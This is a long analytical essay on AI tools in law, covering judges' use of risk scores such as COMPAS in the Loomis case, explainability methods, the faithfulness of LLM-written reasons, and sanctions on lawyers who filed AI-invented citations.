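Whether overruling an algorithm helps depends on the judge. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges, while the worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing and found that judges also departed from the recommendations in ways that correlated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

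Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores, which they think should ease fears of automation bias. Stevenson and Doleac even found that the recommendations had less effect over time. This is good evidence about risk scores, mostly American ones, but weak evidence about chatbots, because the review excluded software for legal research or document drafting.

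Some lawyers' distrust of chatbots also looks well founded. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. When New Jersey's public defender office tried LLMs itself, it found hallucinations, poor handling of legal nuance and incomplete answers. That distrust would be excessive if it also kept defenders from using AI to transcribe recordings.

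### Why chatbots and risk scores get different treatment

Workload can be at most part of the explanation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research suggesting that it affects how people respond to automated advice, and a lawyer with a deadline tomorrow has less time to check that advice. But American bail hearings often last only minutes, and judges still override the risk scores.

The work a user has to do after rejecting the output probably matters more. A judge who ignores a risk score can make the same decision they would have made without it, but a lawyer who rejects a draft brief has to write another one.

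A judge also usually forms a view of the defendant, whereas a lawyer often asks a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. Bo and colleagues made participants answer before seeing the advice because people who are shown the question and the advice together in an experiment may engage less and rely too much on the advice. A lawyer who already has a firm view may also rely too much on the tool. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, and a lawyer who asks for cases that support the client is likely to agree with the answer.

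The type of task may contribute too. The same paper notes that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, and sending someone to jail probably feels more subjective than finding a precedent. Experience may also make people overconfident. *Knowing About Knowing* links overestimating one's own competence to poor reliance on AI, and a judge with 20 years on the bench may overestimate how well they can predict who will reoffend.

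The last difference is in who sees the mistakes. If a judge releases someone who scored as low-risk and that person commits a serious crime, the judge may read about it in the newspaper. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the judge can't see when detention was unnecessary. A lawyer may never learn that a chatbot missed an important case, and may learn that it invented one only when the other side points it out.

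John and colleagues' survey of 380 Indian law students fits this explanation. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. But the survey took place at a single point in time, and the cause may run the other way, since students who don't check citations may have used invented ones without noticing. The students were also a convenience sample and reported their own habits.

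### What improves reliance

Most measures against over-reliance make people more suspicious without making them better at telling good output from bad. Bo and colleagues tested three: a reminder after the advice to verify it, highlighting on words the model had been less sure of, and an argument for an answer that didn't name the answer. On LSAT questions, all three reduced over-reliance, but only the reminder improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. None clearly improved that balance when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants also took significantly longer when the answer was withheld.

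Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect of a one-line reminder would last. People learn to ignore warnings that appear every time, and the participants saw theirs for less than ten minutes. A warning that appeared only on risky output, such as a citation the software couldn't match to a database, might keep its effect longer.

Making users think looks more promising. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people became better at following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones when the AI asked them questions. Neither written explanations nor charts comparing performance had a significant effect. Before answering, a legal research tool could ask, "Which court will hear this case?" or "Was a federal agency a party?" The answers would also give the tool facts it needs.

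Penalties work differently, because they make it riskier not to check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that sanctions and malpractice claims keep lawyers checking even though it is expensive, but the growing list of incidents shows that some still don't. Of the Indian students, 82% knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, and 53% checked AI output only sometimes. At least a third must therefore have done both, though most students presumably had no court filings to submit. Sanctions also mainly protect documents that a judge reads. Nobody files a contract memo in court, so an error in one may stay hidden until the deal goes wrong.

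Practice at finding errors might help more than warnings about them. John and colleagues propose exercises in which students look for hallucinations in AI output. Law firms could run similar exercises by mixing planted errors, which researchers have used to test citation-checking software, with correct citations. They could then measure what share of the errors each lawyer catches and what share of the correct citations each lawyer wrongly rejects. Nobody seems to have published such figures for practising lawyers.

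### Loss of skill

Lawyers can catch an omission only if they know what should have been there, and they learn that largely by doing research themselves. If AI does the research, they may gradually get worse at checking it. The evidence that this happens in law is thin, since the Minnesota and Cornell experiments with students were short and had conflicting results.

The argument about sanctions in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* concerns whether lawyers habitually check, not how well they check. A lawyer who fears a fine will look up all 30 citations but may still miss a case that should have been cited.

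It is also unclear how good the old skills were. The practitioner who wrote in Slaw says litigators have long copied citations from old templates and relied on headnotes, the summaries printed above judgments, instead of reading the cases. The commenter, who has practised for more than 30 years, has never seen this and wonders whether North America differs from Britain. If the practitioner is right, some lawyers have less skill to lose than their profession assumes. Junior lawyers who never start doing research are probably at greater risk than experienced ones who stop, because the experienced lawyers can still draw on decades of cases.

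## What kind of explanation can a lawyer or judge use?

Judges have to give reasons that the losing side can understand and challenge on appeal. In Wisconsin, for example, an appeals court can overturn a sentence if the judge didn't explain the reasoning for it. Lawyers have to defend what they tell a court, and a judge who asks which authority supports a claim won't accept that the software found it. An explanation from software is useful to judges and lawyers if it helps them check the output or helps the other side challenge it, but many explanations do neither.

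### A secret score in Wisconsin

The best-known ruling on an unexplained output is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that compares a defendant's record and interview answers with data on other offenders. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

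Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, kept its method secret. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times), but not how the program turned the answers into scores. He argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the judge had relied on accurate information. He also objected that the scores described a group instead of him, and that the program took his gender into account.

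All seven justices rejected his appeal. They reasoned that Loomis could correct the answers and argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong. They accepted the use of gender because men reoffend more often than women, so a program that ignored it would misjudge both. But they ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not treat them as decisive on whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must also explain other factors that independently support the sentence.

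Every report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings that the method is secret, that some studies suggest racial bias, that nobody had tested the program on Wisconsin's population, and that its developer intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) adds that the developer said he hadn't designed it for sentencing. Another warning is that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department gives the example of someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence.

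The right to correct the answers is less useful than it sounds. If the police had arrested Loomis nine times instead of 12, he could have pointed out the error, but he couldn't have known whether correcting it would lower his score. Nor could he argue that the program gave arrests too much weight, because the company wouldn't reveal the weight.

Requiring independent reasons doesn't fully solve the problem either. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that the scores carried little or no weight. Yet the judge had named the risk assessment as a reason for ruling out probation. Once a judge has seen a score, nobody can test their statement about what they would have done without it.

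A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings don't tell judges how far to discount a score. The warnings mention "questions" about racial bias but leave out the finding that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed that analysis. *Algorithmic Injustice* similarly complains that the court offered only warning labels. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted sentencing judges to record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the defendant. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief, since the court "needed all the help it could get". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

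The Harvard comment also predicted that judges would find it hard to go against a risk score. Later research gives this prediction less support, since American judges often override the scores. The criticism of secrecy is stronger, because a judge can't work out how much weight a secret score deserves, and a defendant can't show that the judge gave it the wrong weight.

### One prediction, several explanations

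Suppose software reads the file of the homeowner with the cracked walls and predicts that her claim is out of time, because the surveyor's 2020 letter started the three-year period. Her lawyer wants to know whether the prediction is right and how to respond if the engineer's side argues the same.

Some methods estimate how much each part of the input affected a model's prediction. LIME makes many copies of a document with some words removed, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. *Contrast Is All You Need* (2023) uses LIME to show which words led a model to put a legal provision in a particular category.

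SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose the model estimates a 40% chance that the claim is out of time when given neither of two phrases in the letter, 80% when given only "slight movement in one wall", 30% when given only "no repair needed", and 60% when given both. The first phrase raises the estimate by 40 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its weight is the average, 35. The second phrase lowers the estimate by 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its weight is −15. The two weights add up to the 20-point rise from 40% to 60%. *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option* (2024) uses SHAP to colour the passages of a judgment red if they push towards the predicted outcome and blue if they push against it, with darker shades for stronger effects.

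The colours show the homeowner's lawyer that the letter strongly influenced the prediction, but not why slight movement should have alerted a sensible owner, which is what the judge will ask. The colours may be most useful when they look wrong. If the darkest red falls on the homeowner's postcode, her lawyer has a good reason to ignore the prediction.

In *SIDU-TXT* (2024), legal experts judged such colours in asylum cases. They found that LIME mostly highlighted stop words (very common words such as "the"), while Grad-CAM highlighted detailed facts and evidence, including medical assessments and the order of events. SIDU-TXT, the study's own method, occasionally missed critical details. But experts can only judge whether the highlighted words are legally relevant, and a method that highlights "the" may be accurately showing what a bad model relies on. *Explainable artificial intelligence,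 lawyer's perspective* (Górski and Ramakrishna, 2021) also compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on legal texts, and noted that studies of how users experience such methods were lagging behind.

A second approach is to show similar past cases. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, distinguish several kinds. For the homeowner, a factual example would be an owner who received a similar letter and lost. A counterfactual example would be the closest case with the opposite result, perhaps an owner whose surveyor had called the movement harmless. A semi-factual example would be a case with a difference that didn't change the result, such as one where the owner was abroad when the letter arrived and still lost. Lawyers already argue from similar cases, but they have to work out which principle connects them.

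Some evidence suggests that court staff like this approach. Bex's *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law* describes a program for a Dutch court that hears more than 50 appeals against traffic fines a week. The program extracted dates and amounts from each file, found similar cases and predicted the outcome. The three paralegals who tested it found the extracted facts and the similar cases useful. They considered the prediction useless without an explanation and read the arguments themselves. However, the search for similar cases was separate from the prediction, so the paralegals valued the cases as research material, not as an explanation of the prediction.

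Software that applies written rules can list the steps it took. For the homeowner, it would show that the six years ended in 2022, that she ought to have known about the damage in 2020, that the three years therefore ended in 2023, and that the claim is out of time. Her lawyer can check every step and see that the second is the one to dispute, but the program can't explain that step because someone typed it in.

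Other rule-based explanations describe a model that doesn't use rules. A method called LORE runs the model on variations of a case and derives a rule that matches the model's behaviour on similar cases. It also lists changes to the case that would reverse the result. For example, it might report that the homeowner's claim would be in time if the letter had arrived less than three years ago. The rules have to be short enough to read, but Prajescu and Confalonieri point out that a short rule may describe the model less accurately.

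### Arguments and counter-arguments

An argument-based system represents a dispute as a set of arguments that attack one another. In Dung's standard theory, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it fails. Suppose the engineer argues that the letter started the three-year period. The homeowner replies that "slight movement" was too vague to worry a sensible owner. The engineer answers that the letter also recommended a second inspection. The homeowner replies that the surveyor rang a week later and withdrew the recommendation.

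Nothing attacks her last argument, so it stands and defeats the engineer's point about the inspection. Her argument about vagueness then stands too, and the engineer's claim that she is out of time fails. If the phone records show that the surveyor never rang, each of these results reverses and she loses. Her lawyer therefore knows that the case may depend on proving that the surveyor rang.

Many systems also break each argument into parts, using a model by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The engineer's claim is that the owner ought to have known in 2020. The letter supports this claim on the general assumption that sensible owners follow up warnings about their walls. The Latent Damage Act backs up that assumption by making it matter what the owner ought to have known. The model also includes exceptions, such as when a surveyor has told the owner not to worry, and the degree of confidence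 in the claim.

Some versions also rank the values behind the arguments. In one of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples, a bank customer whose account was hacked wants a refund, and the bank replies that it authenticated the payment correctly. The customer wins if the court ranks customer protection above fairness to the bank. A judge can see this ranking and change it, whereas a model trained on past rulings would contain some such preference implicitly.

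Prajescu and Confalonieri compare explanations based on examples, rules, a mixture of the two, and arguments, and conclude that arguments suit law best. Legal conclusions are open to revision, and a user of an argument-based system can add a counter-argument and see whether the result changes. Arguments can also show who has to prove what. But Prajescu and Confalonieri go too far in claiming that explanations based on examples or rules can't be challenged. A lawyer can deny that a rule's condition is met or point out how a past case differs, and HYPO was already generating replies that pointed out such differences in 1987. The advantage of an argument-based system is that it works out what a successful challenge would change.

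An example from Prajescu and Confalonieri shows how easily such a system can be misread. A driver hits a pedestrian who crossed on a red light. They find that the pedestrian wins because the pedestrian's set of five compatible arguments is larger than the driver's set of four. But the theory looks for sets that can defend themselves and to which no further argument can be added, regardless of their size. Their list of attacks produces two such sets. In one, the driver was distracted and is at fault. In the other, he reacted as well as he could, and neither side's main claim stands. The graph therefore shows the judge which fact to investigate, but doesn't settle who wins.

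The comparison includes no evidence from users, and Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in courts among the open challenges. Like the old expert systems, argument-based systems also take a lot of work to build, because someone has to write down the arguments and the attacks between them for each area of law. An LLM could draft the arguments with less work, but a lawyer would have to check whether each one was sound and whether any good ones were missing.

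### Reasons written by a language model

An LLM can imitate all of these explanations. If the lawyer asks why the homeowner's claim is out of time, it can write a paragraph that quotes the letter, cites the Act, compares the claim with a precedent and answers her likely objections. The paragraph may be good legal analysis without being a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what produced the output.

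An LLM writes its text in order, so reasons written after the answer can't have produced it. They are text that plausibly follows the answer. Reasons written first can influence the answer, but so can parts of the prompt that are missing from the reasons.

The homeowner's lawyer could test whether the LLM's reasons are faithful by giving it the same file twice. The second time, she adds a remark that the senior partner thinks the claim is out of time. If the answer changes from "in time" to "out of time" but the reasons discuss only the surveyor's letter, they are unfaithful, because the partner's remark changed the answer. She would have to repeat each version several times, since an LLM's answers can vary even when the input is the same.

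Prajescu and Confalonieri suggest that requiring a model to produce structured arguments forces it to reason in a structured way. This is true of a program that computes its result from the arguments, but an LLM that fills in a template with a claim, an exception and a reply may have reached the claim in some other way.

People's stated reasons don't always reflect how they reached a decision either. The judge who sentenced Loomis gave one account of the risk assessment's role at sentencing and a different one afterwards. In Shenzhen, judges decide first and an LLM then drafts the reasons, so the draft can't record how the judge reached the decision. Appeal courts often don't need to know how a judge reached a decision, because they can assess whether the stated reasons justify the result.

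The same is true of a research memo. If the statute and the cases support the LLM's conclusion, it doesn't matter to the lawyer how the LLM reached it. A faithful explanation matters much more for a score or a prediction, because the only reason to believe either one is the method that produced it. If a model predicts that the homeowner will lose because people from her postcode usually lose, a well-written explanation about the letter will lead her lawyer to argue about the wrong thing.

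Gultekin-Várkonyi warns that fluent text invites deference and argues that hallucinations hide how a system reached its output, which could leave legal guarantees of explanation and human oversight with little effect in practice. This is a legal argument rather than an experimental finding, but an experiment with a Dutch police system suggests that giving people reasons makes them more compliant.

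The Dutch police receive more than 60,000 reports of online trade fraud a year, many of which don't describe a crime. Their system picks out facts from a person's report, such as that they paid and received nothing, and applies rules based on the criminal code and police policy. It then advises the person whether to file an official report. In an experiment with more than 1,700 participants, the system advised everyone not to file. Of those given no explanation, 40–60% filed anyway, compared with 20–35% of those given one.

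Bex concludes that explanations increase trust. But the experiment doesn't show that participants became better at judging the advice, and an explanation might have persuaded them even if the advice had been wrong. The system agrees with police case workers 80–90% of the time, so some of its advice is presumably wrong. Its reasons were at least faithful, because the program had applied the rules it displayed. An LLM's reasons could be just as persuasive without being faithful.

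Outside the experiment, about 60% of people filed a report against the system's advice even when it came with an explanation, perhaps because they had lost real money and were angry. The police case workers who processed the reports saw the system's recommendation without reasons and ignored it. Case workers and paralegals may therefore need reasons before they will consider a recommendation, but this doesn't show that reasons help them spot a bad one.

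### Explanations that make checking easier

A quotation from the source requires the least trust from the reader. In the homeowner's case, the software would show the sentence in the scanned letter about slight movement, beside the Act's words on what an owner ought to have known. The lawyer can confirm in seconds that both are genuine. The quotations don't explain how the software reached its prediction, but they are what the lawyer would have to show a judge.

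The student trials provide the best evidence for this approach. Highlighted passages saved time, and the Default Assistant's linked quotations also improved accuracy. But the trials didn't compare quotations with an LLM's unsupported reasons. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* cites a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text made legal experts trust AI summaries more and spend less time editing them. That is an improvement only if the summaries deserved the trust, since people who edit less may also miss more errors.

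Highlighting can show where a statement came from, but not what a summary left out. The deposition paper therefore describes a prototype that uses an LLM to turn the transcript into a list of single facts, each with page and line numbers. The software marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary, so the lawyer can add important details that were left out. It also flags insufficient citations. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited passage contains the amount without mentioning life insurance. Another screen compares two summaries and shows which facts appear in both, in only one or in neither.

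The prototype deals with the hardest part of checking a summary, but the paper demonstrates it on only nine transcripts and reports no test with lawyers. An LLM also generates the prototype's list of facts, so if both the list and the summary leave out a fact, the prototype won't reveal the omission. A lawyer could estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of pages, as with police video.

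In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on users, but only on 16 Chinese readers without legal training. The tool turns a court judgment into a timeline, a diagram linking the evidence to the ruling, and a table showing which evidence the court accepted and why. Clicking an item opens the passage it came from. Each participant read one theft judgment as a PDF and another with the tool, and answered five questions about each.

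| Measure | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Readers' own rating of their understanding (out of 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Score on the questions (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

Readers were 28.9% faster and felt they understood much more. Their scores also rose, but the increase could be due to chance. A tool that raises people's confidence more than their understanding may encourage over-reliance, but 16 people are too few to show whether this one did. The researchers had also checked the tool's content against the judgments beforehand, so the study didn't test whether participants would notice a wrong explanation.

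The participants also read a third judgment with the PDF and the chatbot DeepSeek. One said that if they hadn't already read a similar case, they would have been "like a headless fly", not knowing what to ask. Others had to search the PDF to check the chatbot's answers. Participants rated how easily they could verify information at 5.5 out of 7 for the plain PDF, 4.6 for JudgmentLens and 3.6 for the chatbot. These ratings are rough, because participants always used the chatbot last and with a different case. Lawyers know better what to ask, so they may gain less from the diagrams, but they need the links to the source just as much.

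The tool's question-and-answer feature has an "AI Confidence" label that describes how well the source supports an answer. Chen and colleagues are clear that the label isn't a probability that the answer is correct, but a hurried reader could easily take it for one.

### What an explanation can't establish

Even a complete and faithful explanation doesn't show that an output is right. If Northpointe had published every weight in COMPAS, Loomis could have seen which answers raised his score and argued that some shouldn't count. He still wouldn't have known whether people with high scores in Wisconsin reoffended more often. To find out, someone has to follow defendants over time and compare their scores with what they did. New York had done this and found the accuracy of the general scale satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending, while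 a 2010 study found that the general scale met the usual standard and the violence scale didn't. Defendants need the weights to challenge their own scores, but they also need studies like these to challenge the program.

An explanation also can't show that the software has found everything. Suppose the homeowner's file contains a second letter, from 2021, in which the surveyor wrote that the movement had been seasonal and had stopped. If the software missed it, the coloured words, similar cases, rules and quotations could all describe the first letter accurately, and her lawyer could check every one and still give her the wrong advice. An argument-based system would at least let the lawyer add the second letter and see the result change, but only after someone had found it.

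The Wisconsin court's requirement of independent reasons is a sensible test for other tools that advise judges. A judge who agrees with the prediction about the homeowner should be able to explain, without mentioning the software, why a sensible owner would have acted on the letter. The homeowner can then challenge that explanation on appeal, as she could any other. The test wouldn't catch a judge who saw the prediction first and found reasons for it afterwards, so courts could also have judges write down a provisional view before they see the software's answer.

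## Who is responsible when the tool is wrong, and can they meet that duty?

A judge who follows a tool's prediction has to give reasons for the decision, and a lawyer who files a tool's draft has to answer for every line. If the tool was wrong, courts hold the signer responsible, and hardly ever the company that sold the software. This seems fair when the signer could have found the mistake by checking, but less fair when the mistake is a missing case or a subtle misreading, because the signer usually can't find out how often the tool makes such mistakes.

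### What a signature certifies

American lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a federal civil case certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. Courts judge the signer by what a reasonable lawyer would have done at the time, so a lawyer who acted in good faith can still violate the rule.

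The American Bar Association applied lawyers' general duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", and they may get help from people who know the technology better. The opinion is only advice, because each state makes its own binding rules.

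New York's rule, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers civil and criminal cases in all the state's courts. It is based on the idea that lawyers' existing duties apply to every document they submit, with or without AI. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), courts should therefore not ban AI in court papers or make lawyers disclose that they used it.

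A court that wants a specific rule may adopt the model rule in the appendix. It requires any lawyer or person without a lawyer who uses an AI tool to prepare a court filing to review the filing carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they reviewed the filing and that it contains no such material, and the court may punish them if either statement is false.

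This certificate covers only fabrication. A brief that cites only real cases but omits the case that binds the judge would satisfy it, although the lawyer might still have breached the general duty of competence. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule in a southern state that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That rule probably covers wrong page numbers as well as invented cases, but it doesn't cover omissions either.

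### Invented cases on both sides

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. One had done the research and the other had signed the brief. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel as saying that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a phrase taken from Rule 11. The fine was $5,000. At the time, the lawyers could plausibly say they hadn't understood what ChatGPT was.

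*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* shows how little that explanation is worth three years later. Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued a Mississippi city over legal fees, and the lawyers on both sides cited cases that didn't exist. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cited cases, four in the city's filings and two in Withers's. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state, sponsored by a local lawyer. The *Sanctions Order* of 8 June 2026, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, describes what each of the four did.

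The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm that had started using an AI research tool about ninety days before Judge Aycock raised the problem. The firm had a policy requiring its lawyers to verify the tool's output, and most of the professional courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. She told the judge that the tool's designer had built it for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, and then said that it did cover the region. Aycock found that the lawyer had known about the limit and had acted in bad faith. The lawyer also pointed out that her statements of law were correct, even though the cases she cited for them were fake, but Aycock gave her no credit for what an earlier decision had called a "stroke of pure luck".

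Withers's lead lawyer worked alone and had no AI policy. She had used an AI drafting program for about six months and said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, she filed more invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

Neither local lawyer had used AI or known that the lead lawyers were using it. Both had let their signatures appear on filings without checking the citations, and one had never seen the filings. All four lost their places in the case and face disciplinary referrals. The lead lawyers paid fines of $3,500 and $2,500 and may not appear in the district for two years. The local lawyers paid $1,000 each. The clients lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers.

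Williams uses the Texas firm's policy as an example of procedure that can't replace evidence, since it told lawyers to verify but not how much verification the tool and the task required. The order suggests a simpler explanation, that the lawyer checked nothing. Looking up four cases takes minutes, and nobody needs an error rate to know to do it. She also knew the most important fact about the tool's limits. *Withers* is better evidence against relying on training, because a lawyer who had taken several courses on AI made the same mistake as one who had never taken any. Aycock ordered a course only for the lawyer who had never taken one.

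### Firms and the companies that sell the tools

Aycock punished the lawyers and not their firms. In another case, a court spared a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but ordered the chair of its AI subcommittee to pay $2,500 personally. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a blog post by the commentator Brinsa, reports that the lawyer had attributed quotations to real judgments that did not contain them. When he corrected the filing, he only removed the quotation marks, so it still misdescribed the cases. The policy seems to have protected the firm without preventing the error.

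A policy on AI tools can also miss AI built into other products, such as search engines. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent, which the newspaper understood had come from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation unsatisfactory, according to the extract in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A lawyer may not think of using a search engine as using AI, so a firm is probably safer with a rule that covers every citation, whatever its source.

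The American rules put no duty on the seller. The Texas firm in *Withers* had met its tool's designer at a professional training course, but the order does not affect the designer. Williams cites the 2025 study led by Magesh, which found that the documentation for commercial research tools did not identify the uses that call for caution. A firm could try to recover its losses from a seller, but software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability. No contract can transfer the duty that lawyers owe the court. In a passage Aycock quotes, that duty "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel".

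### Judges and their staff

Judges also sign work that other people draft, and some have issued rulings with the same kind of mistake. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in July 2025. In an October letter, he told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' rules, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, told Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order that Wingate later replaced. In both cases, lawyers for the parties had noticed the errors.

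Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, and neither judge paid a fine. A party harmed by such an error can ask for a correction or appeal, but only if someone notices it. Lawyers have less reason to look up every case in a judgment they have just won than to check their opponent's brief.

The judiciary of England and Wales updated its guidance on AI in October 2025. Judges remain personally responsible for everything issued in their names. Sargeant notes that the guidance treats human oversight as the main safeguard, although no evaluation of a tool in use in Britain has tested whether that oversight works.

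In the same month, New York published an AI policy for its judges and court staff, the court system's first according to Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct*. According to Williams, the policy treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may invent citations. The courts' technology division approves products for their security, not for how well they perform a particular task. All staff must take AI training, and the courts keep their prompts as records open to audit. An advisory committee adds that judges may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. Some of Britain's Supreme Court judges would reject that distinction because they regard writing as part of deciding.

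Lawyers are allowed to use tools that the courts they file in consider unsuitable for court staff. This is partly reasonable, because an opponent and a judge will both read a lawyer's brief, while only an appeal tests the judge's work. But the courts have judged a class of tools unreliable for legal research and left lawyers to reach that conclusion for themselves.

### The European Union's rules for courts

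The European Union's AI Act is unusual because it puts duties on the companies that build the tools. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular set of facts. This category also covers similar tools for arbitration and other ways of settling disputes out of court, but not tools for law firms. The same research product could therefore be high-risk when a court uses it but fall outside this category when a law firm does.

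Article 6 exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk because its task is limited. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or prepare for an assessment. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people.

Examples from England show how this would work, although the Act doesn't apply there. Birss's check for contradictions in a finished judgment improves work a person has already completed, so it would probably be exempt. A tool that researches the law for a Crown Court judge would be high-risk. A summary of the case file is harder to classify because it looks like preparation, but a judge who relies on it may never see what it left out. The company that builds the system makes the first assessment, and it has an interest in calling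 the task preparatory.

Builders of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, which includes helping users stay aware of automation bias. They must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. This comes closest to giving lawyers and judges the information they lack, but they could not tell from a single accuracy figure how often a research tool misses a controlling case.

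These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amended Article 113 moves the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. A European court that buys a research assistant before then can ask for its accuracy figures, but the Act doesn't yet oblige the seller to supply them.

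### What Charlotin's database can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. It lists decisions in cases where AI produced fake citations or other false material. The total was 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

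The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better AI models for most of the decline and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, but the total has grown by 1,622 since late December, so about 230 of the additions seem to be older decisions that Charlotin found later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. If newer models mostly misdescribe real cases, which judges notice less easily, the database could also gain fewer entries while the number of misleading briefs stays the same.

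The database gives no error rate for lawyers and can't show who makes the most mistakes. Its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. Most entries involve people without lawyers, according to Hicks. The barrister Matthew Lee found the same in a British collection that reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% to people or companies without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. He includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors. People without lawyers may use AI more, or judges may check their citations more often.

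The database does show that courts in dozens of countries have met the problem, and how they respond. Penalties have become heavier than the $5,000 in *Mata*. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* five days before the *Withers* order. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs.

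### Duties without error rates

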